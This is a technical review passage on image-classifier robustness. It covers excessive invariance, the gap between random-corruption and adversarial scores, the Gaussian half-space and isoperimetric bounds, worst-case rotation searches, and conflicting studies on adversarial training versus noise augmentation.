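To find such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards, from its final numbers to the image that produces them. Only some of the final numbers are class scores, and the rest don't affect the label. They combined the class scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, where the network was about as accurate as ResNet-18. For an ordinary ResNet-152, they used a gradual search to produce images whose scores almost matched.

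On images of digits, a new classifier trained only on the ignored numbers was more accurate than the original one, so the network had preserved the information needed to tell the classes apart but didn't use it in its final decision. This resembles refitting the last layer, and it shows why a successful refit doesn't reveal which features the original classifier used.

Jacobsen and colleagues created a version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel added to the left border identified the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images, but its error rose to 73.80% when the researchers removed the pixel, compared with 90% for guessing. Erasing a patch over the digit would leave the pixel visible, so a network that relies on the pixel could pass an erasing test without using the digit.

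They blame the usual training objective, which gives a network no reason to look for further cues once it has found enough to predict the label. Their alternative adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and penalises the main network when the second classifier succeeds. For networks of the same design, this lowered the error on digits without the pixel from 57.09% to 34.73%, which is still high.

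### Small changes that turn one digit into another

If changes can be any size, excessive invariance is easy to find, because any misclassified image of another class would count. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore limited the size of the change. For each MNIST digit, their program found the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and copied some of the difference into the original. In one version, the successful changes affected about 26 pixels on average. In another, every pixel could change by up to 40% of the range from black to white.

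Forty people labelled the results. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of labellers agreed on a new digit. The attack on a few pixels succeeded for 55 of 100 images, and the attack with the 40% limit succeeded for 37 of 100. One researcher also edited 50 images by hand within that limit, and 88% of the edits succeeded.

They then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of the test images, no change within the 40% limit could make it give a label other than the original. On the 100 automatically changed digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but some of the changes it covers turn one digit into another, and the network kept the original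 label for those too.

Tramèr and colleagues trace such behaviour to features that are robust and predictive in the dataset but do not define the class. Their example is the number of bright pixels in an image, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but presumably has little to do with being an 8 in general. Moderate blur or a small rotation barely changes the total amount of ink, so a classifier that uses this kind of surface feature can pass both tests.

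A tester can check for excessive invariance by adding edits that change the label, such as closing the gaps of a 3 to make an 8, or replacing a dog on a lawn with a fox. People have to confirm the new label, and the score is the share of edited images that the classifier gives that label. Suppose classifier A scores 88% on ordinary corruptions and 84% on these edits, while classifier B scores 93% and 35%. B scores higher on corruptions but often misses a change in the object itself.

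The editing can leave traces, such as a visible outline around the inserted fox. For comparison, the tester should replace some dogs with other dogs in the same way. If the classifier labels those images correctly but still labels the foxes "dog", the traces are unlikely to be the cause.

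## Why random corruptions and adversarial attacks measure different things

A classifier can correctly label over 90% of randomly altered images but only about 1% of images altered by an attacker. The figures can differ this much because a corruption test measures how often random changes cause errors, while an attack searches the allowed changes to each image for one that causes an error.

### The error set

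Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both scores through the error set *E*, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. *E* is a region of that space. If *p* is the distribution of clean images and *q* that of corrupted ones, then

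corruption robustness = P(*x* ∉ *E*) for *x* drawn from *q*

adversarial robustness = P(*d*(*x*, *E*) > *ε*) for *x* drawn from *p*

Here *d*(*x*, *E*) is the distance from a clean image to its nearest error, and *ε* is the attacker's size limit. Both definitions assume that the changes leave the label unchanged. Corruption robustness depends on how much of *q* falls inside *E*. Adversarial robustness depends on how close *E* comes to the clean images, so even a tiny part of *E* near them is enough to lower it. Some researchers report the distance itself, as in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), which averages it over all images.

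The scores also differ in how well a tester can estimate them. Random draws give an unbiased estimate of corruption robustness. Estimating adversarial robustness requires a search for changes that cause errors, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, while keeping the total change within the limit. This search can miss errors, so accuracy under attack can overstate adversarial robustness but not understate it.

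### The half-space formula

For a linear classifier, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines the distance to the nearest error. Such a classifier compares a weighted sum of pixel values with a threshold, so its decision boundary is flat. For a given image, the error set is the half-space on the other side of that boundary. Suppose a correctly classified image lies at distance *d* from the boundary, and a tester adds noise with standard deviation *σ*.

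1. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry the image across it.
2. The noise is independent and equally strong in every pixel value, so this part is a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*, whichever way the boundary faces.
3. The noisy image is an error if this number exceeds *d*. The probability of that is *μ* = Φ(−*d*/*σ*), where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *t*.
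4. Solving for the distance gives *d* = −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*).

Ford and colleagues give an example with noise of standard deviation *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so *σ* is about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

A typical noisy image is much further from the original than the nearest error is. The squared noise in each of the *n* pixel values averages *σ*², so the distance is about *σ*√*n*. For CIFAR-10 this is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error, which is 0.23. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, a change of size 0.23 is about one brightness level out of 255 in each, which a person would not notice.

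As the number of dimensions grows, a typical noisy image gets farther from the original, but the distance to the nearest error stays the same. In three dimensions, a typical noisy point would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error at 0.23. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it would be about 39 away, with the error still at 0.23. Noise spreads its changes over all directions, so very little of it points towards the boundary, while an attacker can put the whole change in that direction.

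The distance also grows slowly as the error rate falls.

| Error rate under noise with *σ* = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance. An ordinary corruption test could not detect most of that improvement. If a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 noisy copies of an image, its error rate on that image could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

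The error rate in the formula is for one image under repeated draws of noise. A tester can't use the average error rate over a test set instead, because it combines images at very different distances from the boundary. The formula is only an approximation for neural networks, because their boundaries are curved, but Ford and colleagues found it fairly accurate for most of the networks they tested.

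### The isoperimetric bound

A related result holds for boundaries of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, as Ford and colleagues use it, concerns the noisy copies of one image. If a share *μ* of them, less than half, are errors, then

median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error ≤ −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

If a classifier has an error rate of 1% under noise with *σ* = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, however the classifier was trained. The median distance to the nearest error equals this bound when the error set is a half-space.

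The bound holds for any classifier, but it assumes Gaussian noise that is independent and equally strong in every pixel value, and it uses straight-line distance. It also applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be wrong only when the noise moves the image by more than 5.71. At *σ* = 0.1, this happens in about 1% of draws. The median noisy copy is then about 0.16 from an error, as the bound requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from its nearest error. A poor score under noise therefore doesn't prove that an attack on the clean image will succeed. That conclusion also requires the boundary near the image to be roughly flat.

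### Corruptions that the formula does not cover

The half-space formula relies on noise with the same strength in every direction, but many corruptions change images in only a few directions. Suppose a linear classifier's weights sum to zero. Adding the same amount to every pixel value then leaves its weighted sum unchanged, so random brightness changes never cause an error, however close the boundary is.

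The derivation also fails for blur, rotation and erasing. A blur of fixed width turns each photograph into one blurred photograph, which the classifier gets either right or wrong, so there is no error rate between 0 and 1 to put into the formula. Rotating an image through every angle traces a curve through the space of images. Testing along that curve can show which parts of the curve lie in the error set, but not how close the error set comes to the clean image in other directions.

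These changes are also large when measured pixel by pixel. A patch over 10% of a CIFAR-10 image replaces about 307 values. If they change by 0.3 on average, the distance between the original and patched images is about 5.3, more than 20 times the distance of 0.23 in the example. Small rotations look minor to a person but can also be large by such measures, as *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out.

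An attacker's limit could in principle be large enough to include such changes. But *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* points out that very large limits are impractical because they also allow changes that badly degrade the image. Attacks therefore usually have small limits, such as 8/255 for each pixel value. Even noise with *σ* = 0.1 changes about three quarters of the values by more than that, so a corruption test and an attack often cover different sets of images.

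### The same ten rotations, scored in two ways

Random corruptions and adversarial attacks can give very different scores even when both use the same changes. Suppose a tester rotates each image by ten different angles, and the classifier fails at each angle with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Its average accuracy is 90%. The probability that it fails at one or more angles is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so its worst-case accuracy is about 35%.

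Real failures are correlated, because an image that a classifier gets wrong at one angle is often hard at others too. Suppose the average failure rate across ten angles is 10%. If failures were independent, the worst-case failure rate, which is the share of images that fail at least once, would be about 65%. If the same 10% of images failed at every angle, it would be only 10%. In a less extreme case, 90% of the images fail at each angle with probability 0.02 and the other 10% with probability 0.82. The average failure rate is still 10%, but about 26% of the images fail at least once. The worst-case rate can also exceed 65%, and would reach 100% if each image failed at exactly one of the ten angles.

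Figures from Engstrom and colleagues show how strongly a network's errors on different random changes to the same image can be correlated. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. With one random change per image, a standard CIFAR-10 network classified 60.93% of images correctly. If errors were independent, it would classify only 0.7% of images correctly under every one of ten random changes, but the actual figure was 20.13%. For an ImageNet network, the figure would be about 1% if errors were independent, but it was 47.83%.

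An average score therefore can't be converted into a worst-case score without the results for individual images.

### Searching for the worst rotation

Engstrom and colleagues also tested rotation alone, at 31 evenly spaced angles from −30 to 30 degrees. For worst-case accuracy, an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at all 31 angles. The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training.

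| Dataset | Unrotated | Random angle | Worst of 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 95.68% | 70.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 75.36% | 24.71% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% |

A search over rotation angles is adversarial because it picks the worst angle for each image and network, but every image it uses is an ordinary rotated one. The attacker is limited in how far the image can be rotated, rather than in how much its pixel values can change.

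Trying every setting is feasible because there are so few. Combining 31 angles with five sideways and five vertical shifts gives 775 settings, and searching them all reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.80%. A gradient-based search over the same range reduced it only to 62.69%, slightly above the 60.93% for a single random change. The network's loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shift vary, so a search that follows the slope gets stuck on a low peak. A tester who used only the gradient search would have greatly overestimated the network's worst-case accuracy.

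The angles that fool a network are often scattered. A network may be right at 10 and 20 degrees but wrong at 14, so testing a few angles can miss failures between them. The worst-case score also tends to fall as the tester tries more settings. Here it fell from 20.13% with ten random changes to 2.80% with 775. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the searches are the same. More random draws make an average more precise but don't systematically lower it.

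Rotating an image cuts off its corners, which might explain some of the failures. To check this, the researchers trained new networks on images placed on a larger black canvas, so that rotation cut nothing off. The standard CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy under rotation was then 12.44%, lower than before, so missing corners were not the main cause.

A single failure among 31 angles is weak evidence about what features a network has learned. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) shows an image that a standard network labels correctly at most angles but calls an "airplane" at one. The network's features evidently still work at most rotations, and the failure shows a gap in how the network uses them. An image that fails at 20 of 31 angles is much better evidence that the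 network depends on the object's orientation. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images failed under only a few of the changes they tested, but a sizeable minority failed under 20% or more.

Training can also affect the two scores to different degrees. In one set of ImageNet experiments, one network trained with random rotations and shifts, and another trained on the worst of ten random changes to each image. At a random angle, the first network's accuracy was 69.28% and the second's was 73.74%, a difference of about 4 points. At the worst angle, their accuracies were 47.25% and 61.06%, a difference of about 14 points.

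### Measures between the average and the worst case

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, propose the statistically robust risk as an alternative to worst-case scores. If *L* is a measure of how bad a prediction is, and *x*′ is a randomly changed version of image *x* with label *y*, then

statistically robust risk = mean over images of [mean over random changes of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*)]

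When *L* is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this measure is the error rate under random corruption. Clean error is the special case in which the corruption leaves the image unchanged. Like clean error, the measure is an average, so it can hide rare failures.

Wang and colleagues use medical imaging to explain why average performance under random noise is sometimes a better guide than worst-case performance. Suppose no allowed change can fool one network on 80% of scans, but random noise from the equipment often fools it on the other 20%. If the noise fools it half the time on those scans, the network gets 10% of all noisy scans wrong. Another network might get only 5% wrong, even though an attacker could fool it on many more scans than the first. The second network is safer for a hospital with noisy equipment and no attacker.

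*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure that lies between the two extremes. The measure counts an image as correct if the classifier is wrong on no more than a share *ρ* of the random changes. The table shows the paper's results for a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. In every row except the first, each pixel value could change by up to 8/255.

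| How an image is scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged image | 94.38% |
| Average over 100 random changes | 91.31% |
| Right on at least 90% of them (*ρ* = 0.1) | 86.35% |
| Right on at least 95% (*ρ* = 0.05) | 84.20% |
| Right on at least 99% (*ρ* = 0.01) | 79.17% |
| Right under a PGD attack | 1.25% |

For at least 78% of the images, the attack fooled the network but at most one of the 100 random changes did. Changes that fool the network therefore exist near almost every image, but they are rare. The same group's training method raised the score at *ρ* = 0.01 to 88.55%, while accuracy under attack stayed below 1%. Researchers now compare training methods on this kind of score, for example in *PRBench* (2025).

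With only 100 draws, the strictest of these scores is imprecise. An image with a true failure rate of 2% should not pass at *ρ* = 0.01, but it has about a 40% chance of passing because it fails at most once in 100 draws.

The conditional value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance, is the average loss over the worst share of the changes, such as the worst 5%. Unlike a count of failures, it also reflects how badly the classifier does on those changes. Robey and colleagues use it in training because it is easier to optimise than a count of failures.

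Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, instead use a sliding scale with a setting *q*:

(mean over random changes of *L*^*q*)^(1/*q*)

At *q* = 1 this measure is the average loss, and as *q* increases it approaches the largest loss. If the loss is 0.1 at nine of ten angles and 3 at the tenth, the measure is 0.39 at *q* = 1, 0.95 at *q* = 2 and 2.4 at *q* = 10. The measure is hard to estimate from random draws when *q* is high, because a few rare changes account for most of the result. Rice and colleagues therefore use a sampling method that gradually concentrates on changes with high loss. Their measure is also useful for Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit. A worst case over such noise means little, since the noise could in principle replace the image with anything.

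A tester who has recorded the classifier's prediction at every rotation angle can calculate most of these scores without running the classifier again. If the classifier mislabels an image at 3 of 31 angles, that image counts as about 90% correct in the average, passes at *ρ* = 0.1, and fails both at *ρ* = 0.05 and in the worst case.

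## What studies that ran both tests found

Studies that measured both corruption robustness and adversarial robustness reached conflicting conclusions. In 2019, Ford and colleagues found that training that improved one score on CIFAR-10 usually improved the other, while another group called the two independent. In 2020, a third group reported that networks trained to resist attacks did much worse on corrupted ImageNet photographs. Much of the disagreement arose because the groups used different corruptions, ways of averaging and attack limits in training.

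Most of the experiments involve adversarial training, in which a program attacks the network's own training images and then trains the network on the results. It adjusts the network *f* to minimise

mean over training images of [largest *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) for any change *δ* within the limit *ε*]

where *L* is the loss. Noise augmentation uses the loss for a random *δ* instead of the largest one.

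### Gains on both scores

Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a publicly available adversarially trained network and two networks trained on Gaussian noise. For each noisy training image, they drew the noise's standard deviation *σ* at random between 0 and a maximum, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy averaged over five corruption severities. The overall figure excludes Gaussian noise because two of the networks had trained on it.

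| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 74.0% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Noise, *σ* up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Noise, *σ* up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 51.8% | 41.5% |

Adversarial training also gave the best accuracy under attack, and noise augmentation gave a smaller improvement. The half-space formula predicts a link between robustness to noise and robustness to attack, because moving the decision boundary away from an image makes errors rarer under noise and harder for an attacker to reach.

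The averages hide large losses on fog and contrast. At the mildest contrast setting, the adversarially trained network was 8 points behind the ordinary one, about the same gap as such a network has on clean images. At the strongest setting, it was 30 points behind (55.29% against 85.66%). The result also depends on how much noise is used in training, since the network trained with *σ* up to 0.4 did worse overall than the ordinary one.

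On MNIST, the link between the two scores did not hold. An adversarially trained network scored 98.4% on clean digits, close to the ordinary network's 99.2%. With Gaussian noise of *σ* = 0.3, the adversarially trained network scored 78.2% and the ordinary one 96.9%. With noise that turns random pixels black, they scored 27.5% and 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute the adversarially trained network's lower scores to thresholding, in which it treats each pixel as either black or white.

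Thresholding could help against an attack but not against noise. Suppose a network turns every value above 0.5 white and every other value black. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't move a purely black or white pixel across the threshold. Gaussian noise with *σ* = 0.3 is unbounded, and pushes about 5% of the black pixels over it.

Ford and colleagues also used noise to check claims about resistance to attacks. Several published defences for ImageNet had appeared to work only because they disrupted the gradients that an attack follows, so the attack missed errors that were still there. None of these defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a network does better under attack but no better under noise, the tester should first suspect that the attack is missing errors. This pattern is a warning sign and not proof, because the MNIST network showed it too and its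 resistance to small changes was real.

### An unchanged average

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They chose ten kinds of corruption, including rotation, shifts and covered patches, which ImageNet-C lacks. They had found that training a network on one type of noise protected it against other types, and that the same was true of blur, so they included only one of each to keep either from dominating the average.

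Robustness here is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained on PGD attacks.

| Corruption | Ordinary | PGD-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | +0.16 |
| Interference pattern | 0.81 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| Covered patch | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
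| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The mean did not change because the gains, mainly on noise and blur, happened to cancel the losses. Laugros and colleagues concluded from the unchanged mean that the two kinds of robustness are independent. But if noise counted three times and blur four times, as in ImageNet-C, the mean would rise from 0.83 to 0.88, and adversarial training would seem to help the same networks.

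The opposite experiment gives better evidence of independence. Training a network on all ten corruptions raised its mean score from 0.85 to 0.97, but its score under a PGD attack was 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.42 for the PGD-trained one. High accuracy on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence of accuracy under attack, at least when the network has trained on those corruptions.

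### Large losses on fog and contrast

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks from other groups. The AlexNet in the table had learned to resist universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images.

| Network and training | All of ImageNet-C | Without the noise types | Fog | Contrast | Pixelation |
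|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 39.1% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 45.0% | 47.9% | 49.1% | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 35.0% | 35.9% | 4.6% | 9.3% | 54.1% |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 21.1% | 23.9% | 18.1% | 14.7% | 28.2% |
| AlexNet, universal adversarial | 22.2% | 23.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 42.3% |

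Fog and contrast account for about half of the total loss in each ResNet. Both ResNets improved on pixelation, and their other results were mixed. For example, the adversarially trained ResNet-152 did about as well as the ordinary one on Gaussian noise (35.2% against 35.7%) but much worse on defocus blur (22.1% against 45.1%). The adversarially trained model also had an extra layer for removing noise from its internal signals, so adversarial training may not be the only cause of the differences.

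Part of the loss comes from lower accuracy on all images. In a separate test by Rusak and colleagues, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 75.2% on clean images and the adversarially trained one 60.5%. Corruption lowered those scores by an average of 36 and 31 points, respectively. By the ratio that Laugros and colleagues used, the networks would score 0.52 and 0.48. So the adversarially trained network looks much worse by accuracy, slightly worse by the ratio and slightly better by the drop. With fog, however, its accuracy dropped by 55 points, compared with 29 for the ordinary network.

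The image files can also affect such comparisons. Rusak and colleagues used the public ImageNet-C images, which are JPEG files. Ford and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks, one ordinary and one trained with noise augmentation, on those files and on the same corruptions without the extra compression. On the uncompressed images, noise augmentation lowered accuracy on fog from 59.9% to 54.0%. On the JPEG files, it made almost no difference (52.4% without it, 52.3% with it). Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 57% on the uncompressed images and 10% on the JPEG files. Compression can't explain a fall from 49% to 5% under fog, but it could easily hide or create a difference of a few points.

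### The size of the attack used in training

Early studies mostly tested existing adversarially trained networks, whose developers had chosen the attack limit so that the networks would score well under attack. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) varied the limit. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial training gave 82.7% when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, but only 73.8% with the usual limit of 8/255.

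Their explanation is that larger limits reduce clean accuracy, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The network that best resists attacks is therefore not the most accurate on corrupted images. At a limit of 1/255, clean accuracy was 93.3%, 1.8 points lower than the 95.1% from ordinary training, but accuracy on corrupted images was 8 points higher.

The attack limit does not explain every difference between the studies. Ford and colleagues found a gain of almost 5 points on CIFAR-10 from a network trained at the usual limit, while Kireev and colleagues, who used a smaller network and different training settings, found a small loss. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the best limit on each pixel value raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 47.7%, and the best limit on the straight-line distance between the original and changed images raised it to 48.4%. A well-chosen limit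 may thus prevent the large losses that Rusak and colleagues reported on ImageNet, but there is little sign of a large benefit there.

Kireev and colleagues chose the attack limit using the same 15 corruptions on which they reported results, which could have made the method look better than it is. To check, they also chose the limit using the separate validation corruptions and got the same results.

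Noise augmentation is just as sensitive to its settings. A network trained only on noisy images with *σ* = 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level, and its loss was higher with less noise as well as with more. On CIFAR-10, training on noisy images alone gave 80.5% accuracy on corrupted images, while training on an equal mix of noisy and clean images gave 85.0%. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the figures were 46.7% and 55.2%. Ordinary training scored 47.5% there, so noise augmentation could appear slightly harmful or very helpful, depending on whether clean images were included.

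Kireev and colleagues attribute this to how far the noise moves images. Noise with *σ* = 0.05 moves nearly every CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 2.8. Training on such images controls the average loss at that distance but guarantees nothing at smaller distances. Adversarial training with a straight-line limit of 0.1 controls the worst loss everywhere within that limit. It still improved accuracy on corruptions that move images more than ten times as far, which the researchers explain only tentatively.

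The limit also matters when measuring accuracy under attack. Rusak and colleagues found that training with added noise raised this accuracy from 18.1% to 28.1% on ImageNet, whereas Laugros and colleagues found almost no benefit from training on corruptions. Rusak and colleagues let the attack change each pixel value by up to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. The attacks by Laugros and colleagues were between 5 and 50 times larger. If an attack reduces accuracy almost to zero both with and without training on corruptions, it can't show whether that training helps against smaller changes.

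Rusak and colleagues also developed a training method that lies between noise augmentation and adversarial training. A second, small network learns to produce the noise that causes the classifier to make the most errors, and the classifier trains on that noise. Unlike an ordinary attack, the noise doesn't depend on the image, and the network draws the change to each pixel independently. The learned noise was much more damaging than Gaussian noise. It had to move the median image by a distance of only 16.2 to make the ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify it, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise.

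This method raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 51.1%. When the noise types, which resemble the training noise, are left out, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.7%. Accuracy under the very small attack rose from 18.1% to 28.6% but remained far below the adversarially trained network's 58.5%. Training can therefore improve both scores by different amounts.

### Coarse and fine patterns

Why do fog and contrast so often get worse when noise and blur get better? The explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* is that both kinds of training make a network rely more on coarse patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. For a corruption *t*, let *H* be a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. The share of the change that is fine detail is

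‖*H*(*t*(*x*) − *x*)‖² / ‖*t*(*x*) − *x*‖²

averaged over images and severities. The share is high for noise and low for fog and contrast. On CIFAR-10, the higher it was for a corruption, the more adversarial training and noise augmentation tended to help.

To test the explanation directly, the researchers added noise of a fixed total size at only certain frequencies. When they used only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained and noise-trained networks. Those two did far better than the ordinary network on high-frequency noise.

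They also trained a network behind a filter that removed fine detail from every image. Like adversarial training, this forces the network to use coarse patterns, but it involves no attack. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% on Gaussian blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. Adversarial training produced a similar pattern of gains and losses, which is good evidence that reliance on coarse patterns causes at least part of the trade-off.

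Frequency doesn't fully explain the results, however. The researchers trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest, whereas the training should have helped if only frequency mattered. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse patterns, because coarse patterns carry much more of the information in natural images.

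Frequency also doesn't explain some of the results from Rusak and colleagues. Defocus blur mainly removes fine detail, so adversarial training should have helped, but both ResNets lost more than 17 points. The fall in clean accuracy may explain much of this. Adversarial training also made networks worse at handling shifted images in the experiments by Laugros and colleagues, and shifting an image doesn't mainly change either its coarse or its fine patterns.

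The trade-off can be avoided. AutoAugment, a learned mix of geometric and colour changes, raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77% to 86%, even though the researchers had removed its changes to brightness and contrast. Accuracy rose from 90% to 95% on fog and from 82% to 95% on contrast. Accuracy may have improved partly because the remaining augmentations resemble the test corruptions.

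Even one set of predictions can support opposite conclusions about adversarial training, depending on the metric. In the same study, the adversarially trained network had higher average accuracy than the ordinary one (81% against 77%) but a worse mean corruption error (108% against 100%), which divides the error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averages the results. On fog, the error rate rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a corruption error of 273%. On glass blur, it fell from 43.2% to 19.8%, a corruption error of 46%. The gain on glass blur was larger in percentage points, but the loss on fog had more effect on the mean corruption error because the ordinary network made so few errors on fog.

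### Raising one score and lowering the other

The studies so far changed a network's training images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed its internal signals instead. They controlled class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit in the network prefers one class. If *μ*₁ is the unit's average activity for its preferred class and *μ*₂ its average activity for the others, then

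selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)/(*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.3 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

During training, the researchers minimised

usual loss − *α* × (mean selectivity)

A positive *α* encourages selective units, while a negative *α* discourages them and so makes the network spread the information about each class over many units. The main experiments used ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, with 20 training runs for each value of *α*.

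Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% with *α* = 0 to 17% with *α* = −2, and improved for all 15 types of corruption. Under FGSM and PGD attacks, the order reversed as the attacks became stronger, and the networks with lower selectivity did worse. (FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel value by the same amount, each in the direction that increases the loss.)

Lower selectivity also improved clean accuracy, which could have explained the gain on corruptions, but the result was similar after the researchers controlled for clean accuracy. They also checked whether the attacks had merely failed to find errors in the highly selective networks, and found that disrupted gradients did not fully explain those networks' advantage against the attacks.

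Training for robustness also changed selectivity. AugMix, which improves accuracy on corrupted images, lowered it, while training on PGD attacks raised it. Leavitt and Morcos found that the outputs of less selective networks changed more in response to small changes in the input. A random corruption rarely pushes all the units in a harmful direction, but an attacker can search for a change that does. This is a plausible explanation for the opposite results, although the experiments don't establish each step.

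One change to training can therefore raise one score and lower the other. Noise augmentation on ImageNet improved both, so not every improvement involves this trade-off. An accuracy of 17% is low, and the researchers warn that the effect may not extend beyond image classifiers of the type they tested. On CIFAR-10, lower selectivity helped with 14 of 19 corruptions.

### Predictive but fragile features

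Laugros and colleagues suggest that the two scores differ because ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones use different features. They draw on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which argues that attacks exploit properties of the images that do predict the label.

Take a classifier for dogs and cats, with *y* = 1 for dogs and *y* = −1 for cats, and let *g*(*x*) be the value of one feature. The feature is useful if

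mean of *y* × *g*(*x*) > 0

It is also robust if it still points to the right class after the worst allowed change:

mean of [smallest *y* × *g*(*x* + *δ*) for any *δ* within the limit] > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the class in unaltered images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class without visibly changing the image. Suppose a faint pattern in the fur has a value of 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, so it predicts the class perfectly. If an attacker can lower it by 0.3 without visibly changing the photograph, a dog's value becomes −0.2, which indicates "cat".

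Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn such features with a deliberately mislabelled training set:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog.
2. Change it slightly until an ordinary network answers "cat".
3. Label the changed image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on images made in this way.
5. Test the new network on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

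The new networks classified far more of the ordinary photographs correctly than they would have by guessing, even though their training labels look wrong to a person. A network that learned only from visible objects should have done badly on this test, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

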